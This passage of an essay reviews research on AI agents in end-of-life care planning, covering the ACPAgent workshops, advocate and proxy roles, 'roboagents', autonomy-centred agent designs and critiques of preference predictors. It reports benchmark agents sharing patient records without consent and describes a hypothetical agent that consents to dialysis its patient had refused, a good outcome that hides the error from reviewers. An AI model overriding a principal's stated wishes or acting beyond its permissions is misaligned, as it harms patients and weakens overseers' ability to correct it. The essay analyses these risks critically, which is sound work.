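The agent matched three participants' choices in all five scenarios, but they reacted very differently. A 60-year-old woman who had refused CPR every time was moved. She said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", a phrase that became the paper's title. A 68-year-old man remarked that it had just followed what he wanted and never said no.

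The third, a 54-year-old man, had chosen CPR in every scenario. He complained that the agent was "just very agreeable" and thought he would have learned more if it had challenged him or helped him break down the more complicated scenarios. His criticism is fair for the training stage, when a person who has never thought about brain injury or months on a ventilator needs someone to raise them. If nobody questions a choice at that stage, an advocate has a weak basis for defending it later.

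An agreeable model would be a different and bigger problem after the patient lost capacity, because her relatives and doctors would then be talking to the agent. If it tends to go along with whoever is typing, an insistent son could persuade it to abandon his mother's wishes when it should be defending them. The agent needs to be open to the patient's corrections while she has capacity and to resist pressure from everyone else afterwards. This study doesn't show whether GPT-4o could do this, because no relatives or doctors spoke to ACPAgent.

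The study's most important limit is that every recommendation addressed the participant, who was present and could agree or object. The workshops therefore tested whether an agent could tell people what they would choose, and the idea of an advocate came from the discussions afterwards. Participants were also imagining illness in a single session, not facing a decision in a crisis. The study covered only CPR, and Sim and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios' simple wording may have steered people towards refusing it when the outlook was clearly poor.

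### Between a tool and a proxy

In these discussions, participants imagined four roles for the agent. Many wanted it to act as an elicitor and help them decide. A 62-year-old woman asked it to describe how much she would suffer in each scenario. Otherwise, she said, she would just accept CPR, assuming she would return to normal. Another woman wanted to set a spending limit, such as $500,000, to avoid burdening her children.

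A better tool could supply some of this, but participants also asked for forecasts of their own pain and of how long their savings would last. Nobody can provide those reliably. Sim and colleagues think people expected a computer to remove uncertainty that a human adviser would have admitted, and that designers will need to correct this expectation.

Others valued the agent as an educational tool. One woman felt that the bot was training her to do advance care planning properly, more than she was training it. A 47-year-old hoped to use it to start a conversation with her mother, because she didn't want to feel guilty later for making the wrong choice. But a 67-year-old man doubted that an agent could guide people through advance care planning without a trained professional, and pointed to Taiwan, where nurses lead these conversations.

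Some participants wanted the AI agent to be their legal proxy. One hoped that the choices she had made while clear-minded would override her relatives' emotions. Others wanted a human to sign off on the proxy's decisions. A 41-year-old woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but she also wanted a human witness because it felt "so cold when it's just me and the bot". A 48-year-old man trusted only the doctor for now. Another man thought doctors would still ask the family, who might need a proper sense of closure.

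Participants often moved between these roles as they talked, so the roles don't correspond to groups of people, and a sample of 15 is too small to show which role the public would prefer. Sim and colleagues recommend the advocate based on their own judgment of which role is most feasible and desirable, not on a count of participants' preferences. An elicitor needs a relative or professional to interpret what it finds, and many patients have no such person. A legal proxy needs a change in the law. Sim and colleagues consider the advocate, which falls between these two, the most promising role for the next five to ten years.

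Their argument from the shortage of relatives needs some care, because an advocate that leaves the decision to humans still needs a human to make it. Every hospital patient has a doctor, but an isolated patient has no one who can tell that doctor who she is. An advocate could do this without deciding anything, which would considerably help a patient who would otherwise have a stranger guessing what she wants.

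Participants also liked the agent because it had no stake in the outcome. One suggested that it could act as an independent assessor, so that the children would not bear the responsibility for a hard decision. Sim and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier research, call this role an emotional buffer. A daughter might well find it easier to hear "your mother did not want this" from a machine than to say it to her brother.

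However, an independent assessor weighs everyone's claims, while an advocate takes the patient's side. The man who found the agent too agreeable also wanted it to leave emotion out of its reasoning. Such an agent could not argue for the woman who wanted CPR for her children's sake, because her whole reason was emotional. Even an agent without feelings can serve someone else's interests. One participant said that trust depends on who runs the bot and who owns it. A hospital short of beds would be a poor choice to run or own it, because the hospital could benefit from ending treatment early.

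### Repeating wishes or arguing for them

Sim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advocacy. In static advocacy, the agent repeats the person's preferences without adapting them. In active advocacy, it argues on her behalf and may change along with her. They leave open when each is appropriate.

*Acts of Configuration* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the same 15 participants were cautious when they discussed this further at the end of the workshops. They wanted the agent, when asked, to find, pass on or rephrase what they had already expressed, but not to interpret their values or work out the "right" choice. One man wanted an agent that would never change after he had approved it, because he was asking it "to make my decision", whether or not that was the right one.

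Political theorists similarly distinguish a delegate, who reflects what people say they want, from a trustee, who does what is best for them even when they would currently choose otherwise. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and argues that researchers should also consider AI trustees, since they usually score AI representatives only on how closely these match people's expressed preferences. The man in Singapore wanted a delegate, and he has a strong case for CPR decisions near the end of life, because the answer depends on his values.

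One woman imagined the agent as a "buddy" that would change with her as she aged and her priorities changed, but she also worried about continual learning and liked the stability of a legal document. In the follow-up, Sim and colleagues describe a rough compromise in which the agent keeps changing while the person has capacity, stays fixed once the person loses capacity, and stops operating when no care decisions remain.

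Static advocacy is easier to trust, but it has the same weakness as a written directive. Suppose Ruth, the invented stroke patient whose children disagree about a ventilator, had trained an advocate two years earlier. She told it that she didn't want to be "kept going by machines", but also that life in a nursing home was worth living as long as she knew her family. A static advocate would only show the doctor and her children both statements, with their dates. Her son and daughter would still disagree, each citing a different statement.

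An active advocate could go further and argue that Ruth feared machines that would prolong her dying, so she would accept a few weeks of ventilation with a chance of recovery. This is a reasonable reading, but Ruth never said it. The advocate is now predicting her choice, much as a P4 would, and the same objections to prediction apply. It could be worse than a P4 in one respect, because a P4's designers want it to report how uncertain it is, whereas an advocate speaking in Ruth's name has the job of making the best case for one side.

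The label "active" combines arguing for a person's wishes with adapting them, but an agent can argue forcefully for wishes that it never reinterprets. The clearest case is the workshop participant who panicked and misreported his mother's wish for a quiet death. An agent that only answered questions would probably have been useless to them, because nobody in the room was calm enough to ask it anything. An agent that interrupted to tell the doctor what she had said, and when, might have given her the death she wanted without having to infer anything about her.

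This suggests a reasonable limit for an advocate. It could challenge relatives who misquote the patient, point out that she had considered this situation, and object if doctors ignored her. If the dispute was about how her words applied to a situation she had never discussed, it would say so and leave the interpretation to humans. Sim and colleagues similarly want agents to infer no more than the person intended, state what they cannot know, and log the reasons for major changes so that clinicians can check them. Ruth's children would still have to interpret her wishes themselves, but they would be working from what she had actually said.

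Other researchers have built AI representatives that take a more active part in politics. In *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform for group deliberation, each user's agent learns her views through an interview and takes part when she is absent. She can inspect and correct the result at any time. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question about how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would. That is a good rule for an active advocate too, but a patient who has permanently lost capacity cannot complain if the agent breaks it, as a political agent's user can.

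AI advocates that act for a patient as well as speak for her would raise a further problem, because they might act without her consent. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In each case, an agent had to deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers to get a patient the care a clinician had recommended. The software checked every action, including whether the agent had the patient's permission before it shared her records. Agents achieved everything the case required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, they lacked a permission they needed. Most permission failures across the benchmark concerned the patient's consent.

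All three researchers are affiliated with the company Baba, and arranging a new walker is very different from arguing about CPR. Still, the models were much newer than GPT-4o, and the failure is worrying in an advocate. An agent that gets a patient the right result without her permission is deciding for itself how to represent her. In the administrative cases, it could have asked her. At the end of life, it would have to rely entirely on permissions she gave while she had capacity, such as permission to reveal certain conversations to her children.

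Even an advocate that presented a patient's wishes perfectly might be overruled. Sim and colleagues leave open how much weight its case should have against the views of families and clinicians, and a doctor in Singapore could listen to it and still attempt CPR. The 62-year-old woman who had asked about suffering would rather let the bot decide, because she believed the law would oblige a doctor to resuscitate her and she distrusted relatives "that want you to live no matter what".

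## Giving the AI agent authority to decide

The workshop participant who would rather let the bot decide was asking for an agent with the power a health care proxy has today. It would accept or refuse treatment for her, and doctors would act on its decision.

An AI agent with authority to decide should be compared with the people who decide now. Some patients have nobody to appoint, so a stranger decides for them. Others have relatives who know what the patient wanted but choose something else.

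### Patients with nobody to speak for them

Doctors call a patient unrepresented if she lacks capacity, has no applicable advance directive and has no available surrogate. This definition comes from *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Patients in the ICU*, a 2020 policy statement by the American Thoracic Society and the American Geriatrics Society. GeriPal's *Caring for the Unrepresented* applies the same test to each decision separately, so a patient whose directive covers only CPR may still be unrepresented when doctors propose surgery.

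Nobody has a good count of these patients. *EOL in incapacitated ICU patients with no surrogates* (2007) reports a study led by the ethicist Douglas White in which they made up about 5% of deaths in intensive care. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* found that about 70% of the hospitals surveyed admit someone without family each year, and cites an estimate of 70,000 unrepresented people in the United States in 2017. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 37 staff from 22 hospitals for *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Unrepresented Adults Admitted to Korean Hospital Settings*, and the number of such patients seemed small, though higher in public hospitals than in private ones. These figures measure different things, since a Japanese patient without family may be able to decide for herself. They suggest that unrepresented patients are a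 minority, which the Japanese researchers expect to grow as more people live alone.

Hospitals usually start by treating unrepresented patients as fully as they can. A nurse interviewed for *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions* said that staff assume such a patient is "full code", meaning that they will do everything to keep the patient alive, until they find someone who knows the patient. This default is cautious, but it is wrong for anyone who would have refused treatment. When doctors in White's study considered limiting life support, they usually did so without review by the hospital or a court.

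Hospitals also often refer such patients for guardianship. In *Examining Guardianship Risk of the Unbefriended Utilizing a Socioecological Model*, Marcel (2024) describes guardianship as a protection that also threatens the patient's autonomy, because the guardian gains the power to decide. Sim and colleagues count public guardians among the strangers who may make critical medical decisions. Even when a patient has relatives, care providers or hospital administrators may decide if the family is unsure or disagrees, according to *Health care agents*, a page on the US government site MedlinePlus.

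The best argument for giving an AI agent authority is that a patient may have chosen it to decide for her, and it may have far more information about her than her doctor does. If she had talked with it for ten years, it is hard to see why the guess of a doctor she met yesterday should prevail.

However, hospitals have alternatives to leaving the decision to one stranger. According to *Establishing the right policies on decision making for unrepresented ICU patients*, the 2020 statement recommends a diligent search for a possible surrogate, a multidisciplinary team and a fair procedure. A team can catch one doctor's prejudice, but it may still include nobody who knew the patient. An advocate could fill that gap without having authority to decide. The shortage of relatives is therefore a strong reason to include an informed advocate, but a weaker reason to make the advocate's view binding.

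### Relatives who overrule the patient

The stronger reason for binding authority is that people often ignore guidance that isn't binding. The American Bar Foundation's *ABF Scholar Sheds a Light on Life-and-Death Decisions in Intensive Care* (2019) describes research by the sociologist Susan Shapiro, who spent more than two years observing two intensive care units with a medical social worker. For almost half of the patients who had a directive in the hospital record and whose preferences she could establish, the directive made no discernible difference to whether decisions matched those preferences. Some surrogates insisted on their own wishes, or said it was up to them whether to honour the patient's.

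Doctors may also yield to a family's objections. *Physician perspectives and compliance with patient advance directives* asked doctors about the case of a critically ill leukaemia patient whose wife wanted resuscitation to continue, against his directive. 74% said they would follow the directive, but 78% of those who wouldn't said the wife's demand was important to their decision. *Dying well with reduced agency*, a review of research on dementia, brain injury and frailty, found that strong opposition from the family can override an advance care plan.

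But overruling a directive doesn't always betray the patient. Shapiro also saw directives that someone else had filled in, that used jargon the patient had misunderstood, or that the patient had never updated after changing their mind. *Knowledge Gaps in End-of-Life Care and Planning Options Among Older Adults* cites a North American study in which many hospital patients with directives thought doctors or relatives should override their directives if that seemed best. An agent with binding authority would be a bad choice for these patients, so nobody should get one by default.

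Shapiro concluded that people should choose a human surrogate carefully. The effective surrogates she observed knew the patient well, questioned doctors, made sense of conflicting information, and stood up to relatives while building agreement among them. An AI agent might be good at questioning doctors and making sense of conflicting information, but it is less clear that a grieving family would let it build agreement.

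### The roboagents proposal

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, considers what happens when a patient appoints a chatbot instead of a person to make medical decisions if the patient loses capacity. It calls these chatbots roboagents. The kinds it describes include a personal AI companion and a chatbot not trained on the patient's values and preferences.

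In both cases, the system's authority would most obviously come from the patient's choice to appoint it. *When advance directives clash with family consent*, a 2026 proposal for China and Korea, ranks an appointed human proxy above the next of kin because the patient herself delegated the decision to the proxy. By that reasoning, she could appoint a friend who had never heard her talk about illness, so not knowing her views wouldn't by itself rule out the untrained chatbot.

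But under the same proposal, a proxy's job is to apply the patient's known values. A friend who knew little about her could at least read her letters and talk to her neighbours. A chatbot that knew nothing about her and made no enquiries would be another stranger deciding for her, relying on general tendencies from its training. Like a widely used PPP, it could fail the same kinds of patients everywhere.

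Most of today's unrepresented patients would get the untrained chatbot. By definition, they left no directive that applies, and people who never filled in a form are unlikely to have spent months training an AI companion. They haven't appointed a chatbot either, so its authority couldn't come from their choice. Giving authority to a trained companion would mainly help a narrower group, isolated people who plan ahead. The six workshop participants in Singapore who could not name a trusted proxy might belong to this group.

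The essay also raises problems of autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance. The effect on doctors is easy to overlook. A doctor who turns off a ventilator on a chatbot's instruction may feel that she alone made the decision, because no other person in the room did.

The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could be a patient's surrogate. Four said no and the fifth changed the subject. A human ethicist, asked the same question, thought one might qualify if it could convey the patient's likely wishes rather than just give its own opinion. The chatbots' answers may only reflect cautious training. The ethicist's condition is more useful because it excludes a chatbot that knows nothing about the patient and gives a test for one that does.

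### How an autonomous personal agent works

A developer building a roboagent would probably start with a general personal agent of the kind companies already sell for everyday tasks. OpenAI's dots, for example, keep working between conversations and return to the user when a decision needs human judgment. Meta's Muse pursues a user's goals through connected apps and asks permission before it sends a message or buys something. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Avatar Intelligence* and want such agents to take over many more decisions.

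In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) describes an agent that would get its authority from a mandate given by the person it serves. The mandate defines what the agent may do for her, and she can revoke it. Within those limits, the agent monitors her situation without waiting for a request. Each time something happens, it must choose whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or deliberately do nothing. For example, if it notices a critical warning from her workplace, a burst of messages about a school event and a sign that she hasn't moved for hours, it has to judge which of them justify interrupting her.

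Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership. The company that runs an agent can shut it down, but the mandate may belong to a customer. This would matter to a patient, because a company could shut down her agent when she could no longer appoint another.

An agent also needs to remember the person it acts for. Wu and colleagues' "avatar" would keep a persistent model of its user. One part would hold her values, risk preferences and way of deciding, and another would hold her knowledge and experience. The avatar would infer much of this from her behaviour and keep refining it, so that it could act on her likely intentions while she was away. If a work trip clashed with a parent–teacher meeting she had promised weeks earlier to attend, the avatar might look for a later departure. It would refer the problem to her if neither commitment could be moved.

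Wu and colleagues describe four levels of delegation. At the lowest level, the agent automates parts of a task while the user makes the decisions. At the highest level, the agent runs a whole area of the user's life by itself, and humans mainly check the records afterwards, settle disputes and update its policies. The same agent can work at different levels in different areas, and the user can always change her goals or revoke the delegation.

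They measure progress with the Agentic Oversight Index:

$$AOI = U - \lambda P$$

Here $U$ is the value the agent delivers after running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1. $P$ is the human effort needed to supervise it, as a share of the effort the task would take without an agent, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of that effort. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and two agents both have $U = 0.8$, but one needs 10% of the original human effort and the other needs 50%. They score $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.75$ and $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. More supervision improves the score only if it raises $U$ by more than it raises the penalty $\lambda P$. This scoring is sensible for booking travel, because an assistant that asks about everything saves no time.

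It would be a bad way to judge decisions about life support, because $U$ cannot fall below −1 however terrible the result, while the penalty for supervision has no limit. Suppose a hospital scored each decision separately and averaged the scores. A check that removed a 1% risk of the worst possible outcome would raise the average $U$ by at most 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the check would count as worthwhile only if it took less than 4% of the effort of deciding without an agent, and a meeting of the ethics committee would almost certainly take more.

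Wu and colleagues don't propose using the index in hospitals, and a hospital could choose a $\lambda$ close to zero. They also want agents to ask for confirmation when the stakes are high. But a developer who adapted a general agent for medical decisions might well keep the behaviors that made it successful elsewhere, including avoiding interrupting people.

### Autonomy or representation

Another design starts from the patient's stated wishes and gives the agent only the freedom it needs to carry them out. The table compares this design with the autonomy-centred approach. The middle column draws on work by Wu and colleagues and by Ferreira. The right-hand column uses the accepted rules for human surrogates to extend Sim and colleagues' advocate to an agent that can decide.

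| | Centred on agent autonomy | Centred on representation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A mandate that the user can change or revoke | The patient's appointment of the agent and the wishes she stated while she had capacity |
| Measure of success | Value delivered, minus running costs and human effort | Decisions that match what she said or would have chosen |
| When instructions run out | Infer what the user wants and act, or ask her if the stakes are high | Report the gap and pass the decision to humans |
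| New information | May reveal a better option or improve the model of the user | Helps establish whether the situation she described has arisen |
| Revising goals | The user can revise them, and the agent keeps refining its estimate of them | Only on terms she set in advance |
| What counts as an error | A failed task, a poor result, a needless interruption or an action outside the mandate | A choice she had ruled out, even if it turns out well |

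Most of the safeguards in the middle column depend on a user who can notice a mistake, correct the agent and, if necessary, revoke its mandate. Designs that give the user more control depend on her even more. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a blueprint for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, lets users endorse, contest and override what the system does. When an agent carries out a delegated task, it proposes an action for the user to approve, and she can have the action reversed. Death cannot be reversed, and a patient who has lost capacity cannot reliably oversee an agent in any of these ways.

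A hypothetical patient shows what can go wrong. Daniel is 70 and has no close family. His mother spent her last years on dialysis, in which a machine does the work of failed kidneys. He has told his agent that he refuses dialysis, even for a week and even if doctors expect his kidneys to recover, and accepts dying sooner as a result. Then a severe infection leaves him unconscious with failing kidneys.

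The agent reads the patient's test results, finds a specialist unit with a free bed and confirms that his insurance will pay. It learns that two weeks of dialysis would give him an 85% chance of going home in good health, so it consents on his behalf.

Daniel had considered this very situation and refused the treatment. He gave the agent authority so that someone would uphold his refusal when he couldn't, and the agent used that authority to override it. By the standards of a good assistant, the agent did very well, since Daniel survived, the cost was low and nobody had to supervise it. But the treatment's success would not excuse a friend who did the same as his proxy.

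The good result also makes the error hard to detect. Someone might have asked why Daniel received the treatment if it had failed, but because it succeeded, the agent's record would look excellent to anyone who checked only outcomes. Its developer might then train the next version to do the same thing.

### How far the contrast holds

Ferreira, like Wu and colleagues, could fairly reply that Daniel's agent was badly built. Ferreira says a capable system can make locally correct choices and still fail as an agent if it drifts outside what it was authorized to do. He also says an agent should be able to choose restraint. Wu and colleagues want technical controls that limit an agent's permissions and verify irreversible actions even when the underlying model is wrong.

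If Daniel's mandate had said "never consent to dialysis", a well-built autonomous agent would have obeyed. It could then have found him a hospice bed and good pain relief on its own initiative, which he would probably have welcomed. When a patient has clearly ruled out an option, a strict mandate removes most of the difference between the two designs.

The two kinds of agent differ again when a decision involves something the patient hasn't mentioned. Suppose doctors offered Daniel an experimental treatment he had never heard of. An autonomy-centred agent would estimate what he would want and might accept, because nothing in the mandate forbade it. A representation-centred agent would report that he had given no instruction. Daniel could try to keep the autonomy-centred agent from accepting by listing every treatment he would refuse, but no one can foresee them all. He could also forbid it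 to decide anything he hadn't discussed, but that would make it a representation-centred agent.

A representative cannot simply follow a person's words, either. Suppose Daniel had said only, "No dialysis. I don't want to end up like my mother." His mother was on dialysis permanently, and his doctors are proposing two weeks. An agent has to interpret him whichever sentence it relies on. If it applies the first literally, it might let him die without a treatment he never meant to refuse, and if it relies on the second, it might consent to a treatment he did mean to refuse.

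Doctors find this kind of interpretation very hard. For *Attending Icu Physicians And Residents Do Not Agree About The Applicability*, researchers in a German hospital showed doctors the exact wording of patients' directives and asked whether it matched the medical situation. In the 39 cases where senior and junior doctors' answers could be compared, their agreement was statistically compatible with chance (kappa = 0.13). *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units* describes another German study, of patients who had died in intensive care. Their doctors had judged that half of the directives applied, but a later review of the records suggested that 89% of the patients had met the conditions described in their directives.

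An AI agent might interpret directives more consistently than these doctors, but it could still be wrong, and giving it authority makes a wrong reading more dangerous. An agent that has to decide must answer yes or no even when it doesn't know what Daniel meant, whereas an advocate could say it doesn't know and leave the question open. If Daniel has no relatives, there may be nobody to object to the agent's decision. It would be safer to let the agent decide only what he had clearly covered, and send everything else to a hospital team that hears the agent's evidence.

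Shapiro observed a case, reprinted by the American Bar Foundation, that would test even this limited authority. A 76-year-old man had appointed his wife as his proxy and put in writing that he did not want a breathing tube. He came to hospital for a minor procedure, and tests found liver cancer. That night he had trouble breathing, and at 3:25 a.m., alone in his room, he consented to the tube and a ventilator.

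By morning he was unresponsive and his family was furious. His wife thought he had simply been frightened. His daughter-in-law said that within the past three months he had told her in detail what he wanted, and it wasn't this. The doctor pointed out that the man had in effect retracted his living will and still had a small chance of a transplant.

An agent could have been with him at 3:25, when his family and usual doctors were not, and reminded him of what he had written. It could not have refused for him, because he was still making his own decisions. If it had had authority to decide hours later, it would have had his clear written refusal and his more recent spoken consent, but it could not have determined from them whether he had changed his mind or panicked.

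One patient's wife had the legal authority to speak for him, but before removing life support, the doctors consulted the chair of the ethics committee, asked the night staff what had happened and read his power-of-attorney document. The 2026 proposal for China and Korea would require an ethics consultation whenever a human proxy's decision credibly diverges from the patient's known values, or when the proxy and the family are in conflict. An AI agent with the same authority should be subject to at least the same check.

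## Helping people choose while humans do the speaking

Some researchers would prefer that no AI system ever speak for a patient, which would also mean that hospitals had no AI agent's decisions to check. They would use AI to help people work out and record their wishes while they still have capacity, and later to help surrogates find and understand those wishes. Relatives and doctors would do all the interpreting and deciding. One argument for this view is that a prediction may add little to a patient's own words. Another is that only a person can properly respect another person's wishes.

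### A dilemma for personalized prediction

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani of the University of Oxford argues against the P4, the language model that would learn from a patient's own texts to predict her choice. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A P4 should be accurate, and it should base its answer on beliefs and values that the patient herself expressed. Otherwise it has no advantage over a PPP, which relies on what similar people want.
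2. The patient's messages and records either contain evidence of that kind about the decision, or they don't.
3. If they do, her family and doctors can examine it directly. The P4 is unnecessary, and it is worse than the original evidence, because fine-tuning strips out when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking.
4. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general text it first learned from. At best these are group statistics again, and they mislead the family because the answer looks personal.
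5. So a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and thoughtful exchange, she told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such paralysis. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the exchange itself. If Alice had never written about illness, religion or anything related, the P4 would still produce an answer, worded just as confidently.

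Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church which teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this. Lately she has told a friend she has doubts, but she still gives her family the old view because she fears their judgment. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce the view that appears most often in its training data, so it would probably predict that she wants life support. Developers could give extra weight to recent or private messages, but that wouldn't help here, because she expressed both views recently and in private.

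### Quoting the patient instead

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever, which finds and quotes what the patient wrote. A clinician types in a question, such as whether Alice would want doctors to keep her alive with severe brain damage and very little chance of recovery. The software uses vector search, which turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picks the messages closest to the question. It shows them word for word, with dates and sources, grouped as evidence for or against treatment. Her family and doctors decide how much weight to give them. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the software might return nothing or a few unrelated messages, but it would not make up an answer.

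The sample output in Marchegiani's paper shows both the appeal of this design and a flaw in it. It includes an email in which Alice told her sister that life on machines is "not living", which any family would want to see. But it also lists her organ donor registration as evidence against treatment, and a remark that her faith matters to her as evidence for it. Neither is about life support. Sorting them this way relies on assumptions about what donors and religious people usually want, which is what Marchegiani dislikes about the PPP. The retriever would fit her argument better if it left the sorting to the family.

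Marchegiani accepts that quoting messages exposes more of a patient's private life than a P4's prediction would, and also exposes the people who wrote to the patient. In the mixed case, the retriever would show Alice's family the doubts she had hidden from them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could read the results first. But that reviewer would have to choose between revealing Alice's secret and withholding the best evidence of what she wanted.

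### Evidence scattered across many messages

Relevant evidence can be weak and spread thinly across a patient's records, but the second step of the dilemma treats it as either present or absent. Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, note that it could analyse far more material than any relative could remember. The retriever partly matches this ability because it can search thirty years of email in seconds, but somebody still has to weigh what it finds.

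Suppose a patient never discussed life support but made five remarks over the years, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would accept it. One remark moves the probability of refusal from 50% to only 60%, so a relative might reasonably ignore it. If the five remarks are independent, together they give:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.5^5 \approx 7.6, \qquad p \approx 0.88$$

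A model that combined the five remarks well would have detected something that no single message shows. But if she made them during one bad week, they are hardly better evidence than one remark, and the probability should stay close to 60%. Anyone combining the remarks therefore needs the dates and circumstances that Marchegiani wants to preserve.

The figure of 1.5 could only come from knowing how other people who say such things tend to choose. The model is then relying on group patterns, as Marchegiani could reply, but so is a daughter who interprets her mother's email using her experience of what people usually mean by such words. Personal and group evidence differ in degree, and the first step of the dilemma requires purer personal evidence than any reader could use.

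The dilemma gives a good reason never to show a family a prediction without the passages it is based on, though it does not show that predictions are useless. Earp and colleagues want much the same. In their example, a P4 supports its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. Marchegiani objects that nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular text. A designer could avoid this problem by retrieving the relevant passages first and giving only those to a language model. The family could then read the quotations and ignore the model's interpretation if they found it unconvincing.

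### Training a model on purpose

A person could also create the missing evidence herself. Sim and colleagues report that participants in the ACPAgent workshops wanted to record their preferences while they were at their most lucid. One suggested doing it after something had happened but before things got worse. Earp and colleagues imagine a long spoken interview in which an AI system asks about medical values and uses the answers to build the P4.

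Marchegiani answers that people who have to prepare material in advance would do better to complete an advance directive. This is persuasive for any question a person has answered. If a patient told the interviewer that she would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, her doctors need that statement rather than a model of her. Training might still help with situations she never discussed, but the model would again be inferring her wishes.

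A better use of deliberate training is to let the person correct the inferences while she still can. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft a directive for her to edit and approve. Once she has considered and signed it, the directive states her own wishes, so the P4 isn't speaking for anyone. The danger is that she approves the draft too easily. Some workshop participants may have been too quick to accept a recommendation opposite to the choice they had just made.

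### From inferring preferences to enabling choice

Funer and Hempeler think this kind of help should be a much higher priority. They object that a prediction is not an act of will. They also argue that a wish stated in advance is direct evidence of a preference the patient really formed, while a prediction is indirect evidence even if it is usually right. They do not oppose predictors for patients who left no wishes, but they want developers to put at least as much effort into helping more people state their wishes in advance.

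Health record systems can prompt a doctor to start a conversation about a patient's wishes, templates can point out contradictions in a directive, and an app can simulate what life might be like after an illness. A prediction of what someone would choose can also help if the person sees it while she can still respond. One proposed algorithm would tell a user what percentage of people like her would choose CPR if the chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30%, and she could then decide whether she agreed. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, similarly say that a predicted preference should prompt a question as long as the patient can answer it.

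Most research has focused on uses of AI other than helping people choose. Tan, Ding and Tang (2025), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Advance Care Planning*, reviewed 42 studies and found that researchers had mainly used AI to detect planning conversations that had already taken place. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values, in which few tools helped patients understand their own preferences.

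One system that tries to do so is PreCare, a Taiwanese website. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, first observed five group consultations at a leading hospital and interviewed 14 users of existing planning websites. Those sites ask people to type something about their values and then make no use of it, so a user can enter nonsense and still complete a directive. PreCare has three AI assistants that take over parts of a consultation:

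- A chatbot interviews the user about her values and asks follow-up questions, as the hospital's social workers do.
- Another assistant answers medical questions from a database that three experienced physicians checked. It also suggests common questions, because people often don't know what to ask. For example, many regard a feeding tube through the nose as routine and don't realise how uncomfortable it is.
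- Before the user decides, a second chatbot goes through what each option would mean for her quality of life, her finances and the people who would care for her, as well as its benefits, side effects and long-term effects.

Hsu and colleagues asked 12 people to compare the site with and without the assistants. With the assistants, participants explored their values more, knew more and felt more confident in their decisions, and 11 of the 12 preferred that version. The sample was tiny, and participants' confidence doesn't show that their decisions will last.

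A social worker told the researchers about a person who said nothing during a consultation and chose every treatment. The shocked relatives kept asking questions afterwards, until the person said they wanted to die with dignity and signed a new directive. The questions may have uncovered a real wish, or the relatives may have talked the person out of a choice the family disliked. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions could have either effect, and a satisfaction survey would not show which.

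AI advice can probably influence resuscitation choices about as much as a doctor's advice does. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 189 emergency patients with advanced cancer to read advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. The average change in preference scores in each AI group differed from that in the clinician group by less than 0.4 points, well within the 1.7-point margin the researchers had set. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much any of the advice changed people's minds. The researchers also treated changing preferences as the goal and did not test whether the new preferences suited the patients better. The paper has not passed peer review, and the researchers conclude that satisfaction was higher with AI advice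 although they found no significant difference.

Other projects aim to help people explain their wishes to those who may have to speak for them. *Empowering Older Patients in Advance Care Planning* (Ménard, Singh et al., 2026) evaluates MyCare, which helps older adults identify what matters to them and tell their surrogates and doctors. A team at Northeastern University (2026) is exploring whether language models could help with serious illness conversations in emergency care, which may be a patient's last chance to have one. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) describes a plan to test a chatbot, backed by nurses, for the families of nursing home residents in Hong Kong. Older people there often leave such decisions to their children, who may avoid the subject because they believe aggressive treatment helps. Preparing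 the people who will decide makes sense, but a chatbot used only by the children could leave out the resident's own view.

Earp and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on any of these tools. Health systems have promoted advance care planning for decades, and many people still don't do it. They also cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that planning influences end-of-life treatment decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record but think it calls for better planning tools. They may be right, but PreCare's results don't show whether they are, because nobody tracked what care its users eventually received.

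### Whether respect has to come from a person

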